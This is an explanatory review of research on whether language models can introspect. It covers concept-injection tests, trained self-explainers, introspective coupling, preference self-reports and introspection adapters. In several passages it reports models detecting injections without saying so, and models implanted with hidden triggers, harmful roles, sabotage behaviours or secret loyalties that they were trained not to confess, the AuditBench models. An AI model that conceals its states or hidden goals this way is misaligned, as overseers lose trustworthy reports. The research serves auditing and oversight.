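In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues at Charles University in Prague looked for cases where a model detects an injected concept but doesn't report it in its answer. They injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking about the injection. They had written the model's side of that exchange themselves, so the model couldn't notice the injection from its own odd choice of words. Nothing was steering the model when it answered, so it had to use what remained in its stored activations from the earlier text.

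Judged by its answers alone, the model failed the test, since the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then used the *logit lens*, which takes the activations from a middle layer and scores possible next words as if that layer were the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their much larger models. When these models answered no despite an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection.

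Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also made the model more likely to report the injection by adding to the prompt the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information from earlier text reaches later calculations. The probability of a yes after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.8%.

It would be natural to conclude that the model did better because it understood the experiment, but the rest of the results make this doubtful. The researchers tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so that guessing gives 50%:

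- An accurate description of the injection scored 50.1% on its own and about 70% with the document.
- A false description, which said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model, scored 84% with the same document.
- A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" scored 68% on its own and 84% when the researchers added meaningless filler text.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the document cut the score from 75.2% to 37.9%. These prompts change how willing models are to say yes after an injection, but not simply by giving them better information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the vague question may also be easier because a model steered towards cats could say that a concept seems salient without detecting the interference.

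They also tested whether the activations record which concept they injected. The model chose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, and the researchers measured how much its choice revealed about the right answer. The measure is *mutual information*:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ is the model's choice. $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the choice, $\log_2 9$ or about 3.17 bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 would mean that the choices carried no information about the concept, and 3.17 that they revealed it completely. With the best prompt the score was 1.66 bits, about as informative as narrowing nine options to three. Readings from a layer near the end identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

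This finding is compatible with the claim that detection ignores content, though it appears to challenge it. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injected concept can persist in a model without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and their data support it, since the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance with the prompt that gave 1.66 bits.

### Training small models to detect injections

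If models already carry the signal, a little training might bring it out. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it permanently to Gemma's activations. On 100 concepts held out of training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes Gemma more assertive about signals it already had. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who used fine-tuning to reach detection rates of up to 95.5% and naming rates of 71.2% on new concepts. That fine-tuning also made models less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

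Small models can learn the task too. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. But training a model only to detect injections did little to improve its ability to name them, and neither kind of training helped much when the researchers asked the model to control a concept in its own activations.

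*Introspection Fine-Tuning* trains a model to identify which of several sentences a researcher has injected a concept into. This avoids yes-or-no questions, which are a particular problem in small models because the injection makes them agree with almost anything. The training raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. On a task it hadn't trained on, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so this is weak evidence of a second skill.

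High scores after training are hard to interpret, because training might build a new detector for one artificial signal instead of improving a general ability. The poor transfer that Thompson and colleagues found suggests that it builds a detector. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the ability is more general. In its experiments, the parts of a model that detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise in the model itself. The study leaves open whether models have privileged access before fine-tuning. Researchers at Transluce and MIT have attempted the harder task of training models to explain their own computations.

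### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a paper from New York University, argues that none of this yet shows introspection in a strong sense, and sets two conditions for a convincing test.

The first is privileged access, which they take from Song and colleagues. It requires that the input alone not be enough to pass the test. The second, which they call *second-order computation*, requires the model to have a representation *about* one of its other representations, such as "my normal state has changed". The model's report must come from that representation.

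The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive is using its internal representation of sentiment, but people wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some limit. The rule would detect injections well, and its reports would depend on the model's internal state, but the model still wouldn't be representing its own states as such.

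They applied the first condition to a family of tests that don't use injection. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations as it reads them, then show it some of the labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Success may not show introspection, even though the labels come from the model's activations. The sentences were about right and wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her, so a model could learn the labels from the meaning of the text.

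Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, even though it had no access to anything the model had computed. Second, they derived new labels from a direction in the activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label. A similar test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, about whether a model relies on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt, had the same weakness. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models.

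This is a strong objection to those tests, but it doesn't apply to concept injection. The model can't learn from the prompt whether a researcher has added a vector, so Singh and colleagues agree that Lindsey's test meets the first condition. Their objection to it concerns the second condition.

### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

In Lindsey's test, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model that answers yes could be detecting interference with its activations or just that something is odd. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing and instead added a passage to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

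The researchers first let models answer only that an injection had or had not occurred. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the two-answer test and failed the three-answer one.

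The two-answer result alone is weak evidence against the models. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with volcanoes, and has to say whether its mind contains an injected thought, could reasonably say yes. The third answer gives the models a better option, so their failure to use it is harder to justify.

It is less clear what the failure shows about introspection. A model could have identified the manipulation just by reading the prompt. When Llama called it an injection, it missed something in the text, which may reflect how well it followed confusing instructions more than its access to its activations. Qwen's preference for "nothing happened" doesn't look like sensitivity to odd situations either.

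Singh and colleagues conclude that success on Lindsey's test isn't enough to show introspection, because a system could learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart without any self-monitoring. They don't claim that the experiment proves models can't introspect, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They add that if success on the test were enough, Llama-3.1-70B would be considerably better at introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested, which few people would accept on this evidence.

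Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that a model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking. They haven't run the gaslight test on their model, and its good scores when given a false description suggest that it can't identify what kind of intervention it is reporting. Singh and colleagues couldn't get Qwen2.5-72B to detect injections, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 79–94% accuracy from it when they added any of their documents to the prompt, and 55% without one. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

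Lindsey's sentence-copying test is a partial answer, since the Claude models he tested could distinguish an injected concept from the text to some extent. But he told them which of the two to report, and didn't ask them to identify whether a thought came from the prompt or an injection.

The Gemma circuit is probably the most relevant evidence on the second condition, and it favours the sceptics. Its evidence carriers respond to departures from normal, and its gates add them up. Together they look a lot like the simple rule Singh and colleagues imagine, though with a vast number of inputs instead of one. Macar and colleagues found nothing that amounts to the model describing its own state to itself. Singh and colleagues cite the study as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want, which would show a separate self-monitoring process inside a model.

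For someone who wants a model to explain its answers, the second condition may matter less than the problem with naming. A simple detector would still be useful if its reports were accurate and specific, but the open models' reports are often neither. A doctor would be no better off learning that something unusual had influenced a model's diagnosis if the model misidentified what it was.

### The models that outsiders can't test

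All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Repeating a test on them takes fairly little computing power. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, ran every experiment on one machine with eight graphics processors, and published its code and data so others can check it.

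Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, so they tested open models. The results on Llama, Qwen and Gemma vary so much with layer, strength and prompt wording that they can't establish what Claude does. Lindsey's 20% figure therefore still depends on Anthropic's own tests.

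## Transluce and MIT: training models to explain their own computations

The open models in the injection tests often detected a change in their activations but usually couldn't identify it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues from MIT and the research organisation Transluce tried to train models to describe what happens inside them more precisely. Belinda Li also came up with the example of the doctor and the reflux diagnosis.

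Researchers at Transluce and MIT ran interpretability experiments on a model, the *target*, and wrote each result as a sentence. They then fine-tuned a model, the *explainer*, to produce the right sentence when asked about each experiment, so its answers could be checked against the experimental results. The explainer can start as a copy of the target, but the researchers acknowledge that it is then explaining itself only in a loose sense, because training changes the copy while the target stays fixed.

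Researchers at Transluce and MIT trained a separate explainer model for each of three kinds of question: what a feature represents, what happens when an activation is replaced, and whether a given part of the input affected the answer.

### What a feature represents

The main target for this question was Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had already used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into about 131,000 features per layer. The ground truth for each feature was a description from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, written by a language model based on passages where the feature was active.

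A feature is a list of numbers, so nobody can type it into a prompt. Li and colleagues put the numbers where the model would normally receive a word, in a question such as "What does [feature] mean at layer 9?" One feature at that layer is active on phrases like "rather than". When asked about it, the trained explainer answered "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

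They scored the answers in two ways. In one, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely the answer matched Neuronpedia's description. In the other, a model called a simulator read only the explainer's answer and predicted where the feature would be active in a piece of text:

$$\text{score}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\ \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

Here $a(x,t)$ is the feature's actual activation at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat{a}(x,t,E)$ is the activation the simulator predicts from the explanation $E$. The score is the correlation between the two, averaged over many texts. The score doesn't require an existing description, so the researchers could also use it on whole activations, which the explainers had never trained on.

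| Explainer for Llama 3.1 8B | Match with Neuronpedia's descriptions (out of 100) | Simulator score on whole activations (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

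The copying method shows how well an explainer could do by memorising its training examples. Llama beat it by a wide margin, so it had learned something that applied to new features. It also did better than the much more capable 70-billion-parameter Llama, particularly on whole activations.

The untrained model did surprisingly well on whole activations, though its score is inflated because the researchers tried five settings and kept the best explanation each time. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that such untrained explanations sometimes sound sensible but are entirely made up. The paper's remedy is to train a small add-on, with a few thousand parameters, on patterns paired with known descriptions.

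Llama needed relatively little training data, which matters because describing features is expensive. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in total, it reached 71% of its final score for matching the descriptions, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own, lower final score.

### What happens when an activation changes

*Activation patching* means replacing an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. It is similar to the experiment in which researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

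Li and colleagues gave the target model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. They ran the prompt again with "Rome" in place of "Paris", copied the activations for one token from the Rome run into the Paris run, and recorded whether the answer changed. Each copy covered a block of eight or nine layers.

The researchers then gave the explainer the original prompt, the copied activation, and the token and layers involved, and asked how the replacement would affect the output. A correct answer might be that the most likely output would change to "Italy" or remain "France". They balanced the examples so that about half of the replacements changed the most likely output. Their records list roughly 13,500 training examples for Llama.

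The main score is the share of explanations that exactly match the experiment's result. The explainer has to predict both whether the answer changes and what the new answer is. When Qwen3-8B was the target, Qwen scored 64% as the explainer and Llama scored 54%. Without training, Qwen scored 5%.

### Which part of the input mattered

For the last kind of question, the researchers used a familiar test. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the target's answers with and without it. They then showed the explainer the question and hint and asked how removing the hint would change the target's answer. If the target chose B with the hint and C without it, the correct explanation is that the most likely output would change to C.

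Each target had about 12,600 training examples. An explanation again had to match the result exactly. The table gives the scores for this test and for activation patching.

| Target | Explainer | Activation replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

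In both tests, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Before training, Qwen got 8.9% of the hint questions right. It said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did change the answer for about two-thirds of the test questions. Like the chatbots that failed to mention a hint, Qwen tended to deny the hint's influence until it was trained to report it.

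### Is this privileged access?

Li and colleagues conclude that models use privileged access to explain themselves. The feature results give this only qualified support, because models closely related to the target did just as well. When the target was Google's Gemma 2 9B, its chat-trained version scored 57 out of 100, compared with 43 for Gemma itself and 34 for Llama.

The researchers attribute much of the advantage to similarity between the models' activations. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same activations, so one can use the other's with little or no conversion. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama must learn one. When the researchers trained the larger Llama's conversion in advance, its score for matching Neuronpedia's descriptions rose from 63.9 to 74.1. So part of the original gap came from a difference in format, and a better conversion might narrow it further.

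In the patching test, Qwen outperformed Llama even when the researchers trained it without the copied activation. It still got 59.9% of its own results right, more than Llama got with the activation. Qwen must have been relying mostly on the text and on information it already had about its own likely answers.

The hint test has a similar alternative explanation. An explainer that began as a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Llama would often give a different answer. This self-simulation draws on the model's own processing, but it doesn't require the model to find out why it gave its original answer.

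The hint test also put outside models at a greater disadvantage than Li's definition allows. The question included the hint but not Qwen's original answer, so Llama had to predict that answer as well as how it would change.

This might help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with the same two models. Their explainers saw a transcript that included the target's response. Their training data also differed from Li's, so seeing the response is only one possible cause. In a LessWrong post on the study, the researchers say they are uncertain why their result differs from Li's. They also note that Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted whether a hint would influence them.

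The safest conclusion is that the easiest model to train to explain a given model is often that model itself or a close relative. This is useful when a developer has few experimental results to train on. It is a weaker finding than showing that a model has information about itself that no well-equipped outsider could obtain.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Cheah and colleagues pointed out that a fixed set of explanations can go out of date while a model trains on it. Developers could keep repeating the experiments, but this would take a lot of computation.

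Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this may not always be necessary. They trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour. By the end of training, the model's explanations described its new behaviour better than its original behaviour.

Suppose the original model answers A when a hint suggests A, and B without the hint. The original explanation says that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. The trained model usually gives this new explanation, whereas a model that had only learned to imitate its training examples should still give the old one.

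On hint questions it hadn't trained on, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the correct explanations for the two versions differed, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time.

Guo and colleagues call this effect *introspective coupling*. They also found it when models explained how an instruction affected their judgement of a Reddit poster, and how a user's stated role affected whether the models refused a request. In cases of disagreement, the explanations matched the new behaviour 82% of the time for the Reddit judgements and 63% of the time for the refusals. The hint result also held for four other models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

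### The condition for coupling

Coupling didn't happen when the researchers trained Qwen only on explanations. They also had to discourage its ordinary answers from drifting too far, using a training objective with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the fixed explanation $e$ for the question $q$. The second measures how far the model's probabilities $p$ for answers $y$ to ordinary prompts $x$ have moved from the original model's probabilities $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, and the main experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

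Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations need to stay mostly accurate as the model changes. To test this, they wrote new explanations at every training step, so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest gave random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the explanations were correct. When 60% or fewer were correct, the model became bad at explaining both its current and its original behaviour.

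The 70% threshold is specific to that experiment. The researchers used a higher *learning rate*, which makes each adjustment to the model larger, because even very noisy explanations did little damage at their usual rate. They also trained Qwen at the usual rate on explanations of Llama's behaviour, while keeping Qwen's own answers close to the original. Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still explained itself better than it explained Llama.

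Other results don't fit the hypothesis either. At the highest learning rates, the model drifted far from the behaviour its explanations described, but the advantage for its current behaviour grew. Coupling also disappeared when the researchers trained only a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, even though the model drifted less. They acknowledge that their account of the condition is incomplete. Keeping explanations mostly accurate seems to help but doesn't fully determine whether coupling occurs.

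### Ruling out imitation

The training might have made the model's behaviour simpler, and so easier for any explainer to describe. For example, a model that never changed its answer could explain itself perfectly by always reporting no change. Guo and colleagues checked that the trained model still gave varied answers and was good at recognising when a hint mattered and when it didn't.

They then trained a second copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's behaviour and correct explanations of it. This second model explained the first correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly 88% of the time. The new behaviour therefore wasn't easier for another model to learn. The second model also learned to explain its own behaviour better than the first model's.

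Another test used invented science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The researchers taught Qwen answers to these questions but gave it explanations only for ordinary questions with hints. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the invented questions 90.5% of the time. On new invented questions, where it had been taught neither answers nor explanations, it was right 79.8% of the time. A version that wasn't trained on invented questions performed at chance when explaining this model's answers.

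The researchers also copied activations between prompts and measured how much each change affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained only on explanations and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that training makes the model use much of the same computation to answer and to explain.

The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give *without* the hint. For that answer, the two effects were related only when the researchers copied activations from a prompt where the hint mattered to one where it didn't. They haven't explained why they found no relation when copying in the other direction.

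These tests make simple imitation unlikely, but they are compatible with self-simulation, in which the model answers the question as though the hint weren't there and then reports the result. Its explanations would then change automatically with its behaviour. Guo and colleagues call the effect evidence for a different, potentially stronger version of privileged access, but they don't claim that the models have metacognitive awareness or complete access to their computations.

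Even self-simulation could be useful to a developer. Ordinary post-training can change a model in unintended ways, such as making it more sycophantic, and the model's explanations could reveal such a change if they still described its behaviour accurately. The researchers mixed explanation training with four other kinds of training data, including warm, empathetic replies and direct refusals of harmful requests. In each case, the explanations changed with the model's behaviour.

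After training on one of the two mixtures that the researchers tested for general abilities, the model scored 6.7 points lower on a test of truthfulness and about 5 points lower on school mathematics. The method also requires the original model's behaviour to vary. The original Qwen rarely switched from complying to refusing because of a user's role, so the trained model never learned to report that kind of change.

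### The case for introspective interpretability

In her 2026 essay, Li presents this work as part of a larger programme she calls *introspective interpretability*, which also includes training models to report behaviours they acquired through fine-tuning. She wants a model's descriptions of itself to meet three conditions: they should be accurate, the model should have privileged access to what it describes, and the descriptions should be causally linked to the behaviour.

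The causal link between a model's behavior and its explanations should work in both directions. If developers train a medical model to be less influenced by patients' suggestions, its explanations should change to match. If they instead train it to say that it ignores such suggestions, it should start ignoring them. The coupling experiments support only the first direction. Li thinks the second could make models easier to control and encourage them to use reasoning that people can describe.

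She expects that training a model to explain itself will take less data than training an outside explainer, because the model already has access to its own computations and can reuse what it has learned about language. A model that learned several kinds of self-explanation might combine them to answer new questions, as models have done with other skills.

Li also argues that introspective methods are better than outside ones by definition, since she counts a method as introspective only if it beats outside explainers given the same resources. She recognises that researchers still have to show that such methods exist for the questions people care about. Her optimism about privileged access depends partly on the 2025 results, which have the alternative explanations described above.

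The programme also needs training examples that a model can't explain correctly by guessing. Li points out that in "Paris is the capital of", anybody could guess that "Paris" matters more than "the". A model could therefore give the right explanation without using any information about its own computation.

### Errors and limits in the ground truth

A trained explainer may learn the errors in the experimental results it is trained on. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that received the lowest possible score from the judge. They blamed Neuronpedia's descriptions for about 44% of the failures and the judge for 11%. In another 18%, the feature was active too rarely to describe easily. Only about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer.

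The explainer sometimes did better than its ground truth. For example, Neuronpedia described the feature for phrases like "rather than" as one for technical terms about computation. Llama's descriptions of new features also had a slightly higher average simulator score than Neuronpedia's, at 45.1 compared with 43.3. An explainer can therefore avoid some of the errors in its training data, probably because those errors don't follow a consistent pattern.

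Consistent errors would be harder to avoid. If the model that wrote the descriptions always misdescribed a certain type of feature, the explainer would learn to do the same, and a judge using those descriptions would mark its mistakes as correct. The coupling experiment that allowed 30% of the explanations to be wrong doesn't rule this out, because those errors were random.

A correct explanation can also be too limited to answer the user's question. A feature description describes the text that activates a feature, but not how the feature affects the answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 automatically generated descriptions of the features active in another model's transcripts, and asked it to predict how edits to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better than when it had only the transcripts.

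The patching explanations describe the effect of one replacement and the hint explanations describe the effect of one deletion, so neither covers all the steps that lead to an answer. Nobody has shown that training on these questions makes a model more truthful when a user asks how it added 36 and 59. Each explainer learned only one type of question, and Li lists transfer between types as an open problem.

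Some evidence suggests that training on hints alone may not generalize well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions. Karvonen's group instead trained on edits to real conversations, and the training generalized to hint questions, so more varied examples may help.

Li and colleagues say that people should check a model's explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. But someone who already knows which hint to remove or which activation to replace can run the experiment and doesn't need the model's prediction. An explanation would be more valuable if it identified a cause that nobody had thought to test. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their behaviour in their own words, only the larger one improved noticeably on the hint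 test.

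## Training models to report what fine-tuning taught them

Li and colleagues took their ground truth from interpretability experiments. Researchers can also create ground truth by fine-tuning a model to behave in a chosen way, then asking it what is unusual about its behaviour. The training examples show the behaviour without describing it. If researchers train a model to add errors whenever a user asks it to fix spelling, they know what an accurate report should mention. They can choose behaviours that nobody would guess, such as bringing up tidal pools in every answer, so that a model can't report accurately just by describing a typical chatbot.

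Training examples don't fully show what a model learned from them, so careful studies measure the model's behaviour after training and compare its report with that behaviour.

### Models that predict themselves

Much of this work builds on a self-prediction experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In a typical question, the researchers gave a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to name the next country. A model that would say "Togo" should answer "o". The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and name a country. They did not let the models write out any reasoning first.

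Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then compared models trained on the same records of one model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. More training data didn't close the gap. However, the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

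In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues later found a similar effect in explanations of hints.

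The ability was narrow. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models make predictions by simulating their own behavior. This would explain the failures, because a model probably can't work out a whole review before writing its first word.

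They acknowledge that the task has no practical use, since anyone who wants to know a model's answer can run the model. A correct prediction also doesn't explain why the model would give that answer.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the factors behind their choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on choices made for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between pairs of condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

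$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, converted to a common scale, and $w_i$ is the weight the character gives that attribute. If Macbeth's weights were −80 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area, he would often turn down a larger condo because its ceilings were higher. The models were shown 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

The researchers measured accuracy in three steps:

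1. Each model made 50 new choices for each character. From these, the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using, with a standard statistical method called logistic regression.
2. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a choice but state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers.
3. They calculated the correlation between the stated weights and the estimated ones.

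The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for the models before fine-tuning, so common sense can't explain the result. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and stated weights in the same conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models' native preferences, which they had not implanted, using 100 new characters and new types of choice.

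| Correlation between stated and actual weights | Before report training | After report training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, implanted preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, implanted preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, native preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, native preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The training therefore carried over to native preferences, which nobody had implanted. But these preferences aren't random, so a model could report many of them correctly just by knowing what people usually want in a product such as breakfast cereal. Some of the gain might come from learning to express common sense as a set of preference weights.

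Singh and colleagues call Plunkett and colleagues' finding the most carefully controlled positive result in research on model self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe itself as choosing that way, so it could give the description without consulting its internal state.

### When accurate reports appear

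*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) investigated this question by training open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned the characters' preferences well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. Two mid-sized models tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences.

A model can also learn a preference well before it can report it. In an early saved copy of one 32-billion-parameter model, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

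To see what had changed, the researchers took 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same character, and measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. This suggests that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the reporting layers to use it. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate.

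This is better evidence of introspection than accurate reports alone, because it indicates that choices and reports draw on some of the same stored information. However, all the accurate reporters started from the late copy and all the inaccurate ones from the early copy, so the measure might reflect some other difference between the two copies.

### How an introspection adapter works

A developer would benefit more from a single tool that made any fine-tuned version of a model describe what it learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues built one through Anthropic's fellowship programme and described it in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They extended a method from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). That method could get models to report narrow behaviours but didn't generalise well to other kinds.

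Their tool is a *LoRA adapter*, short for low-rank adaptation. Developers who use LoRA leave a model's original parameters alone and train a small add-on beside them. For one table of parameters $W$, the calculation becomes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $x$ is the input and $h$ the output. The table $A$ compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and $B$ expands it again. The length of that list is the adapter's rank. If $W$ had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 would need only 128,000. Researchers can also attach two adapters to the same model, which is how this method works:

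1. The researchers choose a behaviour and collect examples of it. They usually instruct a model to behave that way and keep the replies that another model judges suitable.
2. They train a LoRA adapter on these examples, without the instruction, to produce a copy of the original model with the behaviour implanted. They made 682 such copies in eight categories, including hidden triggers, harmful roles and simple rules such as always buying the cheapest home.
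3. They write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
4. They attach one further adapter, the *introspection adapter*, to the different copies in turn. They train it so that each copy gives its own description when asked a general question about its unusual characteristics.
5. They try the adapter on copies they have held back, and another model scores the answers. Using direct preference optimization, they then train the adapter to favour accurate reports over made-up ones.

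The objective in step 4 is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the adapter that implants behaviour $i$, $A$ is now the whole introspection adapter, and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. The loss is small when the combined model gives a high probability to the right description $y$ after the question $x$. Because the same $A$ has to work with every $\Delta_i$ and the questions are mostly general, memorising one description isn't enough. $A$ has to make the answer depend on what fine-tuning changed in each copy.

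Whether the model is then describing itself is partly a matter of perspective. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* points out that the order in which researchers attach the adapters makes no difference. They could equally regard the original model and the introspection adapter as a fixed interpreter and plug each set of changes into it. This makes Li's distinction between introspective and extrospective methods hard to apply here.

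### Tests on unfamiliar models

The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Their developers had also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model using one or more auditing tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With the introspection adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined the models' internals.

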